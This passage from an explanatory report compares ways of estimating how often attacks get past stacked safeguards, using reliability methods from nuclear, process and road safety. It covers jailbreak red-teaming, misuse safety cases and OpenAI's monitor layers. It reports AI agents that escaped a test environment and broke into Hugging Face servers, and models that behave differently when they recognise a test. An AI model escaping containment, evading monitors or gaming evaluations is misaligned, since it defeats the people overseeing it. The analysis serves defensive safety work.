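The geometric mean is the median if the true value follows a lognormal distribution between the two limits. Samanta and Mitra report that a review group for the NRC, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), called the choice arbitrary. They accept the criticism but answer that without data any other distribution is equally hard to justify. They tried several, treating the limits as the 5th and 95th percentiles. Under a normal distribution the median is halfway between the limits, which is 53 attempts in the running example.

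Lewis and colleagues thought that most models would give broadly similar answers, and that an analyst who estimated and stated the resulting uncertainty could reasonably use any of them. A factor of two is small in layers of protection analysis.

The lower limit is a worse problem. With many layers or very strong ones, the product becomes unrealistically small and pulls down the geometric mean. For ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time, the rule gives √(10⁻¹⁰ × 0.1), or about 3 in a million. The figure is this low only because of the product, which the rule is meant to correct. Samanta and Mitra warn that the rule increasingly underestimates shared failure as the separate failure probabilities fall.

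### Human error and the order of the layers

People repeat their mistakes, like the technician who miscalibrates one sensor after another. Swain and Guttmann (1983), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis*, give equations for this, with five levels of dependence for an analyst to choose from. If N is the probability of failing at a task considered alone, the probability of failing at it after failing at the one before is

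N + d(1 − N),

where d is 0 for zero dependence, 1/20 for low, 1/7 for moderate, 1/2 for high and 1 for complete. Each level moves the failure probability a fixed part of the way from N to certainty. At moderate dependence in the running example, layer 2's miss rate rises from 0.20 to 0.314 and layer 3's from 0.30 to 0.40. The joint miss rate is 0.10 × 0.314 × 0.40, so about 13 attempts in 1,000 get through.

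The table gives the handbook's usual form of each equation and the number of attempts, out of 1,000, that get past all three layers.

| Dependence | Conditional miss rate | Order 1, 2, 3 | Order 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 6 | 6 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 8 | 10 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 13 | 22 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 39 | 99 |
| Complete | 1 | 100 | 300 |

The order of the layers changes the answer. The chain rule gives the same answer in any order, so at least one column must be wrong about these three layers. At complete dependence, the last column has 300 attempts getting past the stack, which is impossible because layer 1 alone stops all but 100. The equations raise the miss rate of every layer except the first, so the result depends on which layer comes first. Putting the strongest layer first at least ensures that the calculated miss rate for the stack is never higher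 than that layer's own.

For human tasks, the order can matter. Samanta and Mitra note that an operator's error on the first of three components can carry over to the other two, while an error on the third can't affect work already done correctly, and they criticize other models for ignoring this. AI safeguards also run in order, but a filter's miss doesn't usually cause a judge's miss. More often the same input gets past both, and it would do so whichever ran first.

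Whatever the order of the layers, no later layer counts as stopping more than 95% of what reaches it under the equations, even at low dependence. A later layer that missed 1 attempt in 1,000 in its own test therefore counts as missing about 5%. This stops an analyst from reaching a tiny risk estimate by adding one very strong layer on paper.

For two layers with equal miss rates, d and φ are the same number, so methods that were developed separately can be compared. Fleming and Raabe's beta factors range from 0.1 to 0.2, which includes the value for "moderate" dependence (1/7). Yang's two judges, at 0.43, are close to "high" dependence, and the example with 100 hard attempts, at 0.81, is well above it.

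### The road-safety exponent

Road engineers correct the product with an exponent. In the *dominant common residuals* method, they multiply the factors as usual and then raise the product to the power of the smallest factor, which belongs to the most effective measure. Elvik and Høye give the reasoning that the most effective measure partly takes over the work of the others. A more cautious version uses the product of the two smallest factors as the exponent. For three measures with factors of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the product is 0.504, and the methods give:

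- common residuals: 1 − 0.504 = 49.6% reduction
- dominant common residuals: 1 − 0.504^0.7 = 38.1%
- double dominant common residuals: 1 − 0.504^(0.7 × 0.8) = 31.9%

The best measure alone gives a 30% reduction, so the most cautious method adds almost nothing for the other two. Elvik and Høye used the middle method for their chart of the factors that contributed to the fall in Norwegian road injuries.

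Texas officially uses the method. TxDOT's *Dominant Common Residuals Method* recommends it for measures that overlap slightly, and it produced the estimate in the earlier Texas example that 63.2% of crashes would remain. The manual rules it out where any factor is above 1, meaning that a measure increases crashes. If even the smallest factor is above 1, the exponent magnifies the combined effect instead of dampening it.

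The formula has a more serious limit at the other end. In the running example, the product is 0.006 and the smallest miss rate is 0.10, so the formula gives 0.006^0.1 = 0.60. About 600 in 1,000 attempts would get through the combined layers, while layer 1 alone lets through 100. The double version gives about 900. Improving the best layer makes the result even worse. If layer 1 missed only 1% of attempts, the formula would give about 930 for the combined layers.

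This happens because raising a number between 0 and 1 to a small power brings it close to 1, and a strong layer makes the power small. With layer 1 at 0.10, layers 2 and 3 would need a combined miss rate below one in a billion before the formula gave the stack a lower miss rate than layer 1 alone. The same fault can occur in a mild form with ordinary road measures. For example, two measures with factors of 0.7 and 0.9 combine to 0.72, slightly worse than the better one alone. That error is small enough to overlook on a road project, where factors are seldom far below 1, but the method is unusable for AI safeguards that stop 90% of attempts or more.

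### CivicShield's interpolation

Patil (2026), in *CivicShield*, designed a seven-layer defence for government chatbots and tried to correct its combined figure for correlation. The example is an attack that begins with harmless questions and escalates over several turns. Patil estimates from the literature how often it would get past four of the layers: 30% for a filter that classifies the user's intent, 15% for a tracker of the conversation's state, 20% for an anomaly detector and 5% for human reviewers. The product is 0.045%. Patil doesn't rely on this figure, because the three automatic layers all depend on understanding language and might be fooled together. The correction is

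combined miss rate = (product)^(1 − ρ) × (miss rate of the worst layer)^ρ,

where ρ runs from 0 for independence to 1 for complete correlation. Patil calls ρ a correlation factor, but it is a weight for moving between two end points and is not the failure correlation φ. For two layers that each miss 1%, a φ of 0.5 gives a joint miss rate of 0.5%, while a ρ of 0.5 gives 0.1%.

The formula is wrong at ρ = 1 if "worst layer" means the weakest one. When the layers' misses are completely correlated, they overlap as much as they can, so every attack that gets past the reviewers also gets past the other three layers, and 5% of attacks succeed. The formula gives 30%, the intent filter's miss rate, which is six times the rate for the reviewers alone. Using the smallest miss rate fixes this, and at ρ = 0.5 the formula then becomes the geometric mean from the *Reactor Safety Study*.

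Patil's published results don't match either version:

| ρ | Patil's figure | Formula with the weakest layer (30%) | Formula with the strongest layer (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.045% | 0.045% | 0.045% |
| 0.3 | 0.8% | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| 0.5 | 3.5% | 1.2% | 0.47% |
| 0.7 | 8.2% | 4.3% | 1.2% |

The 0.8% and the 3.5% are too high to come from any choice of worst layer, since even a layer that missed every attack would give only 0.45% and 2.1%. Patil presents the 8.2% as roughly a tenfold improvement on single-layer defences, which attackers have beaten more than 90% of the time. But it is higher than the reviewers' own 5%, so on Patil's estimates the four layers together would do worse than the reviewers alone.

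The 8.2% is possible if the 5% applies only to cases that the automatic layers flag, and Patil does describe it by saying that reviewers catch most *flagged* cases. Reviewers would never see an attack that all the automatic layers miss, so the smallest miss rate that applies to every attack would be the tracker's 15%. But then Patil should not have multiplied by 0.05. The product for the three automatic layers is 0.9%, twenty times the figure that the correction starts from.

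Patil also proposes an upper limit on the combined miss rate, based on how much of the same information two layers use. For two layers that each miss 1% and use exactly the same information, the limit is 0.0101%. Two copies of one detector meet these conditions, but they miss together 1% of the time, 99 times the supposed limit. The correlation identity contains the same term, √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)), which is 0.0099 here, and adds it to the product. Patil instead puts the term in the exponent of a factor that multiplies the product, raising it by only about 1%.

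### Guessed parameters

These errors are Patil's own and don't count against corrections in general. Critics of corrections usually object that someone has to choose β, φ or the level of dependence, often without evidence. Patil concedes that ρ is an estimate and calls for measurements. Patil also caps the share of common-cause failures at 0.15, based on how many attack types in a list work regardless of what a layer looks at. But the attacks a chatbot receives may be distributed quite differently from a count of types.

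A parameter that nobody can check also makes it easy to cheat. Suppose the target in the running example is that no more than 10 attempts in 1,000 get through. With the strongest layer first, the stack passes at "low" dependence, where 8 get through, and fails at "moderate", where 13 do. The results of testing each layer separately are the same either way, so they can't show which label is right. Bridges and colleagues avoid this problem by refusing to apply any discount.

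Defenders of correction reply that leaving the parameter out is also a guess, because the plain product sets φ to exactly 0. Eckhardt and Lee show what conditions that value requires. Engineers who lacked data have also long assumed one extreme or the other. Korlapati, Mehta and Isbiliroglu (2026), in *Evaluation of Correlated Failure Effects on Seismic Fragility Analysis*, describe how analysts of earthquake risk have treated component failures as either fully independent or fully dependent. Both extremes look more objective than they are because neither requires anyone to estimate a number.

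A rough guess at φ can also be much closer to the true value than zero is. Take two layers that each miss 1%, with a true φ of 0.1. An analyst who guesses 0.05 gets a joint miss rate of 0.06%, a little over half the true value, while the plain product is too low by a factor of eleven. If the layers are in fact independent, the same guess overstates the joint miss rate sixfold, and the company might pay for a layer it doesn't need. For a severe harm that is usually the better mistake, though the money could have gone towards reducing some other risk.

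This reply justifies some correction but doesn't show how large it should be. A team that has run both layers on the same inputs can count the shared misses and doesn't need a formula. A correction is useful when the parameter has to come from somewhere else, such as an earlier version of the system or a similar pair of layers, but its accuracy then depends on whether the parameter carries over. Fleming and Raabe's narrow range of beta factors was evidence that it might for reactor components. Without comparable evidence for AI safeguards, an analyst can at least report a range instead of a single figure. In the running example, with the strongest layer first, the range from low to high dependence is 8 to 39 attempts in 1,000, and even the low end is a third higher than the product.

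## The case for crediting only what holds under any dependence

A safety team can bound the risk in the running example without guessing at a correlation. Layer 1 stops 900 of the 1,000 attempts even if layers 2 and 3 fail, so at most 100 get through, however the layers depend on one another. The third position credits the stack with only this reduction.

### The Fréchet bounds

The 100 is the upper of two limits that George Boole described in 1854. They are named after Maurice Fréchet, who derived them explicitly in 1935. For n layers with miss rates p₁ to pₙ,

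max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ joint miss rate ≤ min(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ).

The joint miss rate of n controls is at most the smallest single miss rate. It is at least the sum of the miss rates minus (n − 1), or zero if that result is negative.

The upper limit holds because an attempt that gets past every layer must get past the best one. The lower limit comes from counting what the layers stop. In the running example they stop 900, 800 and 700 attempts, or 2,400 in total. That is enough to cover all 1,000 attempts if the layers catch what the others miss, so the lower limit is 0. It rises above zero only when the layers are so weak that these counts add up to less than 1,000. Two layers that miss 70% and 80% of attempts stop at most 300 + 200 = 500 different attempts in 1,000, so at least 500 get through, and at most 700.

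Layers 2 and 3 could miss everything that layer 1 misses, so 100 is the lowest figure that needs no assumption about dependence. The product and the geometric mean, which lies between the product and 100, both require assuming that some patterns of overlap don't occur, even though separate tests can't exclude them.

Yang's counts give an idea of how much this caution can overstate the risk. For the two judges, the bound is 59 actions, twice the 29 that got past both, while the product was about a fifth of the true number. For the text-matching rules and a judge, the bound is again 59, but only 7 actions got past both, and the product was nearly right. The bound was safe for both pairs, whereas testing each control separately could not have shown for which pair the product was nearly right.

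The bound depends on each miss rate being right for the conditions in which the stack will run. Each layer misses 91% of the hard attempts in the earlier example. If an attacker sent only those, as many as 910 in 1,000 could get past the stack, far more than the bound of 100 calculated from the tests.

If the miss rates are uncertain, the guarantee comes from the layer with the lowest upper estimate. Suppose the evidence puts layer 1's miss rate between 5% and 25%, and layer 2's between 18% and 22%. The joint miss rate can't exceed 22%. Layer 2 gives the better guarantee because the team knows its miss rate more precisely, even though layer 1 may well miss less.

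### Counting only the strongest road measure

Road engineers apply the upper bound through the *Dominant Effect Method*, which uses the crash modification factor of the most effective measure and ignores the rest (TxDOT manual, Section 5.4.5.1). In the earlier Texas example, this method left 65% of crashes. The manual describes it as the simplest and most conservative approach and reserves it for measures that overlap heavily in the crashes they affect.

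Gross, in *Estimating the Combined Effect of Multiple Countermeasures*, also recommends the dominant effect method for complete overlap. For partial overlap, Gross recommends calculating both the dominant effect and the dominant common residuals, then using whichever predicts the greater reduction. For example, a central left-turn lane multiplies expected crashes by 0.80, and removing some driveways multiplies them by 0.89. The dominant common residuals method gives 0.76 for the pair. This is a greater reduction than the lane's 0.80 alone, so engineers would use 0.76, which credits the driveway removal with four more percentage points of crash reduction.

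This rule also fixes the flaw that made the exponent formula unusable for strong layers. In the running example, an engineer who followed Gross would report 100 attempts instead of about 600.

For road measures, though, crediting only the dominant effect is a convention rather than a guaranteed bound, because one measure can cancel part of another's benefit. Gross lists such counteracting effects as a possibility. A filter that only blocks can't cancel another layer's benefit, because it can't release an attempt that another layer has stopped. An AI safeguard that rewrites prompts is more like a road measure, since it could turn a request the model would have refused into one it answers. The bound then holds only for miss rates measured with the rewriting switched on.

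### Caps on layers that share equipment

The ordinary control system of a chemical plant performs many functions, and an analyst could list several of them as separate layers. Clause 9.3 of IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic shutdown systems in the process industries, limits the credit for a layer in the control system to a risk reduction factor of 10, unless the company designs and manages that system to the requirements of the standard. Kenexis, a consultancy, notes in a podcast that the clause also allows at most two control-system items to count in any one scenario and requires them to be independent. Five control functions with a factor of 10 each would multiply to 100,000, but the clause limits their combined credit to 100.

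The caps exist because of shared equipment. Ed Marszal, Kenexis's presenter, warns that a controller on hot standby does not amount to redundancy. In a corrected table for the LOPA textbook, AIChE gives the control system a failure probability of 0.1 and credits it only if it has no connection with the initiating event.

These caps are less strict than the Fréchet bound because analysts may still multiply the capped values. Two qualifying control-system layers count as 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, whereas the bound would be 0.1. The 2016 edition of the standard therefore also has a rule for the total. According to Kenexis' *When All You Eggs Are BPCS and SIS Protection Layers*, clause 9.2 sets extra requirements when the ordinary control system (BPCS) and the shutdown system (SIS) together have to supply a risk reduction of 10,000 or more, however it is split between them.

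### Floors on joint human error

Nuclear analysts set a floor on the joint probability of several operator failures. Suppose an accident gets worse only if the operators fail at three separate actions, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 1 in a billion. The NRC suggests in section 5.3.3.6 of its guide NUREG-1792 that the combined probability should not go below about 1 in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the product.

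The guide's reason is that analysts would struggle to defend the claim that nothing outside their model, such as a heart attack, could make all the actions fail. This logic is sound for any stack, because if some cause defeats every layer, the joint miss rate is at least the probability of that cause, however independent the layers are otherwise. The floor is still much less strict than the Fréchet bound, which is 1 in 1,000 for these three actions.

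The number itself has little technical basis. EPRI's *Establishing Minimum Acceptable Values for Probabilities of Human Failure Events* (2010), from the research institute of the American power industry, describes a floor as a placeholder for causes that nobody has thought of. Of the seven responses to its informal survey of utilities, three reported no floor on joint probabilities and four reported values from 0.0000005 to 0.00001. Presley, Parry and colleagues (2016), in *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA*, say that neither 0.00001 nor the common alternative of 0.000001 has a particular technical basis. Both are convenient because they match thresholds decision-makers already use.

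Presley and colleagues also show that adding floors can count one cause twice. If two accident sequences each get a floor of 0.00001 because of the same possible heart attack, adding the floors gives 0.00002, even though the heart attack is no more likely.

A newer EPRI method uses the Fréchet bound as an estimate. *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology* (Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues, 2026) describes how analysts group operator actions that could all fail through one shared misjudgment. If the separate probabilities of misjudgment are similar, they take the lowest as the probability that the whole group fails. They must still set a minimum probability to account for everything the method leaves out, under requirement HR-G7 of the American standard for nuclear risk assessment, ASME/ANS RA-S-1.1-2024.

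Their worked example has seven actions that protect the seals of a reactor's coolant pumps, and the lowest probability of misjudging any one of them is 0.00014. Operators can't misjudge all seven more often than they misjudge one, so this figure should be an upper bound under any dependence. However, a direct analysis of what could defeat all seven gives 0.0005. It includes the chance that operators concentrate on the wrong problem, which the method behind the 0.00014 doesn't consider. The apparent upper bound was therefore too low because one of its inputs was incomplete.

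### Earning credit for a second layer

The obvious objection to the bound is that it gives no credit for a second layer. A company that removed layers 2 and 3 from the running example would report the same 100 attempts as before. Halving layer 2's miss rate from 20% to 10% wouldn't change the figure either. If the layers are independent, layers 2 and 3 stop 94 of the 100 attempts that layer 1 misses, but a company that bases its decisions on the reported figure has no reason to pay for them.

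TxDOT concedes that the dominant effect method is likely to underestimate the benefit when the additional measures also improve safety. Presley and colleagues similarly object that a blanket floor can give a scenario with two or three chances of recovery the same probability as one with four or five. Plants use the resulting rankings of scenarios to decide what operators should practise, so the error can direct training to the wrong ones. EPRI reports that the 0.00001 floor has also moved some events that would otherwise have counted as very low risk into a higher category in the regulator's oversight process.

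Defenders of the bound can reply that a later layer may receive credit, but only with evidence about its conditional miss rate. The industrial rules already allow this. The NRC's floor applies "unless otherwise justified". EPRI would drop the floor if the actions serve different safety functions, are separated in time, and have a successful action between them, because that success shows that the crew has regained its understanding of the situation. In IDHEAS-DEP, a later NRC procedure, analysts first ask whether two human failures are independent or completely dependent, and analyse the pair further if they are neither.

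For the running example, suppose tests show that layer 2 stops at least 40% of the attempts that layer 1 lets through. By the chain rule,

joint miss rate ≤ 0.10 × (1 − 0.40) = 0.06,

and the bound falls from 100 attempts to 60. Layer 3 can only lower the number further, so 60 is a bound for the whole stack even if nobody has tested layer 3 on what the other two miss. If later tests show that layer 3 stops at least a quarter of those attempts, the bound falls to 45.

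Layer 2 is credited here with stopping 40 of the 100, half of the 80 it would stop if it were independent. In terms of the previous correction, the test rules out a failure correlation above one third between layers 1 and 2. The evidence has to come from attempts that layer 1 missed, which are scarce when layer 1 is strong.

Some decisions don't need this evidence. Presley and colleagues recommend leaving the floor out of the main calculation and then applying it as a check. If the decision stays the same, the analysts record the result and stop; otherwise they examine the scenarios responsible. A team could use the Fréchet bound in the same way. If it can tolerate 150 attempts in 1,000, the running example passes even at the bound of 100. If it can tolerate only 10, the example passes under the product but fails under the bound, so the team has to find out how the layers' misses overlap.

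Partial credit also changes which second layer is worth adding. A copy of layer 1 that misses exactly the same attempts has a miss rate of only 10%, but it gets no credit and the bound stays at 100. A layer that reliably stops half of what layer 1 misses lowers the bound to 50, even if it misses half of all attempts and so looks much worse when tested alone.

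## The case for measuring the whole stack

Running both layers together is the surest way to find out how the second handles attempts that the first missed. On this view, a company should test the whole stack, because that is what it deploys, instead of calculating the stack's miss rate from tests of each layer. In the running example, the team would send the 1,000 attempts through the stack and count how many get past all three layers. If 30 do, the estimated joint miss rate is 3%, and the team doesn't have to guess how correlated the layers' failures are or argue that the layers are independent.

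Testing the whole stack also covers faults that no formula for combining miss rates includes, such as one layer rewriting a prompt in a way that confuses the next, or a layer being left switched off. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, OpenAI admitted that its monitors for misbehaving models were not active in the evaluations where this began. Their miss rate in those evaluations was therefore 100%, regardless of how well they had done in separate tests.

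OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company now judges, at each stage of development, whether its combined protections are sufficient. To test the containment around models in training, the company has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, break out, or contact agents they should have no contact with. A model that reaches the internet has got past the sandbox, the virtual machine and the network barriers, so each success counts as a failure of the whole stack.

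### Three quantities

Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three quantities that people tend to run together when they ask whether safeguards share weaknesses:

- *Behaviour-level co-vulnerability*: whether an attacker can get the same harmful behaviours past each layer, using a different prompt for each layer if necessary.
- *Prompt-level co-failure*: whether two layers miss the same prompt. The correlation identity given earlier is about this quantity.
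- *Assembled-stack residual*: what an attacker gets past all the layers running together.

Co-vulnerability is easy to confuse with failure on the same inputs. Alotaibi and Ahmed admit that an earlier version of their work measured co-vulnerability but described defences that "fail on the same inputs", although the inputs differed by design.

Suppose an attacker wants ten harmful behaviours from a model protected by a filter for odd-looking text and a judge that checks meaning. For each behaviour, the attacker finds a smoothly worded prompt that passes the filter and a garbled one that passes the judge. Each layer, taken alone, has then failed on all ten behaviours. But no single prompt has passed both, because the judge blocks the smooth prompts and the filter blocks the garbled ones.

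Testing the layers separately can also miss a shared weakness, because attacks depend partly on luck. One search might beat the filter on five of the ten behaviours and another might beat the judge on the other five, which would suggest that the layers share no weakness. But the judge might also have let through all five prompts that beat the filter if it had been tested on them.

Neither experiment shows what the assembled stack would let through. An attacker who faces both layers looks for one prompt that gets past both, and might find one for all ten behaviours or for none. Alotaibi and Ahmed treat the same layers in a different order as a different system, because one layer may change what the next one receives.

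Chance can make a stack look safer than it is, even when its layers do nothing. Suppose two layers never block anything and an attack succeeds on each behaviour half the time by chance. Tested separately, each layer lets through 50% of behaviours, and 25% get through in both tests. An analyst who counted only that 25% would predict that the stack lets through 25%, but a single attack on the assembled stack succeeds 50% of the time. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's measurements, the assembled stack also let through more than the separate tests implied wherever the comparison was precise enough to show a difference.

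The distinction matters much less when nobody is attacking. In Yang's experiment, every check saw the same unaltered actions, so the share of actions that all of them missed is the stack's joint miss rate.

### A safety case in units of time

Attackers can keep trying, so a per-prompt miss rate is hard to interpret. If each new prompt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who tries 300 prompts has a 95% chance of getting at least one through. How long the search takes, and whether the attacker gives up first, may matter more than the 1% miss rate.

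Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, measure a stack by how long it delays an attacker. The paper was written partly at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Its example is a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could, without safeguards, help a novice cause large-scale harm. The novice has little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if it takes more than two weeks. The developer trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests, runs classifiers on inputs and outputs, checks customers' identities, bans accounts, pays for reports of jailbreaks, and every 24 hours patches the jailbreaks it has learned about.

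In the *main evaluation*, experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the route to harm, and a paid red team tries to get the assistant to fulfil them. Red teamers may reword the requests, take them in any order, and use anything a novice could use, including jailbreaks sold on black markets. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards). All the safeguards except account bans run together.

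The developer doesn't actually ban red teamers during the test, because repeated bans would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results more erratic. Instead, the system notifies them when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. The amount added is based on a separate *ban evaluation*, in which another red team tries to get past the identity checks. Experts then adjust that amount for illegal methods that a criminal could use but the testers can't.

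Each red teamer's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent evading safeguards, including the time for bans. The developer combines these curves and extends them beyond the end of the test. Let E(r) be the number of days it takes to evade the safeguards for r requests, and Q the number of requests a day that a novice would make of the unprotected assistant. Then

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q),

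where p_pre(t) and p_post(t) are a novice's chances of success after t days without and with the safeguards. The novice ends up with the same help, but E(r) days later.

The last step is the *uplift model*, which converts the delay into risk. Experts estimate the number of attempts a year, a, the damage from each success, D, and the distribution f(t) of how long novices are willing to spend. The expected harm per year is

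a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

The developer calculates this once for a world with the protected assistant and once for a world with no assistant, each with its own p(t). The difference is the *uplift*, the harm the assistant adds.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how these quantities combine. Suppose a novice needs answers to 100 requests and makes five a day, so the work takes 20 days with an unprotected assistant. Red teamers need 30 days to find jailbreaks for the 100 requests. They would also have lost ten accounts, each of which takes two days to replace, so the safeguards add 50 days. Ten people a year make an attempt, and one in ten of those who finish the work succeeds.

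| Situation | Days needed | Share of novices who persist | Successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 100 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 20 | 40% | 0.40 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 70 | 8% | 0.08 |

Without safeguards the assistant adds 0.35 successes a year, and with them it adds 0.03. The developer combined jailbreak defences and bans by adding 30 days to 20 days and then looking up how many people would persist for that long. It did not assign a percentage to either safeguard or multiply any probabilities.

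Multiplying the effects of the two safeguards would have underestimated how many novices persist against both. Suppose that 10% of novices would persist for the 50 days needed with only the jailbreak defences, and 16% for the 40 days needed with only the bans. Since 40% persist with no safeguards, the jailbreak defences leave a quarter of those novices and the bans leave two fifths. Multiplying these fractions gives a tenth, which predicts that 4% persist against both. The table has 8%, because most people who would persist for 50 days would also persist for 70. The product would be right if novices gave up at a constant rate, but the rate falls because determined people, like hard prompts, make up a growing share of those that remain.

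Adding days also assumes that the delays come one after another. A novice who opens new accounts while looking for jailbreaks loses fewer than 50 days. The method handles a different overlap well. Someone who finds a jailbreak that the classifiers don't detect also avoids the bans, and the main evaluation reflects this by counting delays only from bans that red teamers would have triggered.

Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, though they think an uncertain model is usually better than none. The uplift model assumes the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. They also say the case is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests, because the total delay is small.

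The delay can also disappear overnight if somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, one that works on any request. Clymer and colleagues therefore require the red team to continue after release, and the developer to repair the safeguards or restrict access within a month of seeing the risk approach its limit. In a simulation with example parameters, the risk took three months to pass the limit after such a jailbreak, so a month was fast enough, but it would be too slow for a harm that somebody could cause in a few days.

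### How many tests a small miss rate needs

The main weakness of whole-stack testing is the number of tests it takes to support a small miss rate. If the true rate is p, a stack gets through n independent tests without a miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A clean run of 300 tests therefore supports a bound of 1%, and a bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean tests. One miss among the 30,000 raises the bound to about 1.6 in 10,000.

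Testing the layers separately seems to require far fewer tests. Suppose each of two layers passes 300 tests without a miss, which puts an upper bound of 1% on its miss rate. Multiplying the two bounds gives 1 in 10,000. If the team instead tested the two layers together and saw no misses, 300 tests would support a bound of only 1 in 100, and all 600 would support only 1 in 200.

The difference comes entirely from assuming the layers are independent. If they are, the claim of 1 in 10,000 is sound and even cautious, because layers with a higher joint miss rate would both pass their 300 tests less than once in 400 tries. But suppose both layers miss the same 0.3% of attempts and nothing else. Each then passes all 300 tests about 41% of the time, and both pass about one time in six if their tests are separate. Their joint miss rate is 0.3%, thirty times the claimed rate, but the test results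 look exactly like those of two independent layers. Without independence, the separate tests support the same 1 in 100 claim as 300 tests of the whole stack, because the joint miss rate can't exceed either layer's own.

In one of Yang's three sets of actions, no bad action got past both the text-matching rules and a judge, but this is weak evidence that the two rarely miss together. The set has only 129 bad actions, so the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 2.3% on the rate at which both miss, and Yang reports a limit for these pairs instead of an estimate. The rules' developers had also used that set to tune them, which weakens the evidence further.

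AI companies can run tests more cheaply than chemical plants can stage accidents, and 30,000 automated prompts is a feasible number. But the tests have to be independent. If a team writes 300 attacks in 100 wordings each, and all the wordings of an attack succeed or fail together, it has only 300 tests and a bound of 1%. The team also has to restart the count whenever the stack changes, unless it can argue that the change did not make the stack less safe. Without such an argument, the hypothetical developer with daily patches would need 30,000 new tests every day.

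The bound applies only to conditions like those of the test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that no one can put a model in every possible environment, and that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. In one OpenAI study, some models often reasoned about the purpose of the test, and these models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one would expect. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models. But a 3/n bound is a claim about the rate itself, so a correct ranking is not enough to support it.

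### Testing later layers on earlier misses

A team can save some of this work by testing each later layer only on the attempts that got past the earlier ones, as it did to earn credit for layer 2 under the Fréchet bound. Suppose it sends 3,000 attempts to layer 1 of the running example, which misses 10% of them. If layer 2 stops all 300 of those misses, its conditional miss rate has an upper bound of 1%. The joint miss rate is then at most about 0.10 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000.

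That is the same bound that 3,000 clean tests of the whole stack would give, so the chain rule adds no evidence. It does save the team work on layer 2, which matters if layer 2 is a human reviewer or a slow model. The team can also reuse the 300 misses to test a replacement for layer 2 without making another 3,000 attempts, but it has to collect new misses if it changes layer 1.

A team whose first layer is strong may want to create more misses. Clymer and colleagues suggest a way to do this for the daily patches. When a red teamer finds a jailbreak, the developer makes edited versions of it and gives them to other red teamers to test how well patching handles each one. This gives many more trials of the patching, but they count as fewer independent tests because versions of one jailbreak resemble each other.

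Yang scored possible additions this way for four stacks of three judges, taking the bad actions that each stack let through and checking which ones each addition would catch. An escalation to a human reviewer counted as a miss. Three of the stacks each let through 19 to 25 of the 560 bad actions. The text-matching rules caught 17 to 22 of those, while a fourth judge caught zero to six, although the rules and the fourth judge had similar miss rates alone. Adding a pack of rules for cloud systems cut the rules' own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but caught no more of the bad actions that the judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 85.7% of bad actions by itself, still caught a total of nine bad actions that the four stacks had let through.

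OpenAI reportedly does something similar with live traffic. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes four layers of monitors. The lowest layer consists of activation probes, small classifiers that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. The next is an AI reviewer that reads what the agent has written and done. According to NDTV Profit, a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag also goes on to further review. This is because OpenAI is still assessing whether the probes catch unknown forms of misbehaviour, according to Diario TI. Activity from training runs of the most advanced models and from internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewer.

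A random sample lets OpenAI estimate how much bad activity the probes miss. Suppose the probes pass a million pieces of activity and the reviewer sees a random 50,000 of them. If the reviewer finds ten bad ones, the estimate for the whole million is 200. If it finds none, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 60. The sample does little to stop misbehaviour directly, since in the first case the reviewer would never see about 190 of the 200, but OpenAI could use it to see that the probes are failing and retrain them.

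The estimate covers only misbehaviour that the reviewer recognises. If the probes miss 1,000 bad pieces of activity in the million and the reviewer would recognise only 200 of them, the sample gives an estimate of about 200. Both layers miss the other 800. The team wants to count these joint misses, but the estimate leaves them out. The team could estimate the missing cases by assuming that the probes and the reviewer fail independently, but testing was supposed to replace that assumption.

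A tester can count joint misses only if they know in advance which activity is bad. OpenAI's post also covers tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, where this is known. NDTV Profit reports that in a replay of the Hugging Face incident, the strengthened monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the real break-in. Diario TI points out that the replay is OpenAI's own reconstruction and that nobody has published an independent check. The replay also covers only one incident, which OpenAI had already studied when it strengthened the monitors.

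## The case for arguing from layers without a combined figure

The next incident may involve a different model, a different sandbox and a different way out. Supporters of the fifth position conclude that developers should not publish a combined figure. Developers would instead describe what each layer does, give the evidence that it works, and explain why no single cause is likely to defeat all the layers. Someone with the authority to stop the project would then decide whether that is enough.

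One reason to avoid a combined figure is that the data behind it go out of date. OpenAI warns that evidence that established confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next, and that newer models may easily spot a test environment that seemed realistic to older ones. It also notes that safeguards that block actions limit what it can learn about how a model would have acted without them. Similarly, when a filter blocks a dangerous action, nobody finds out whether the sandbox behind it would have contained the damage.

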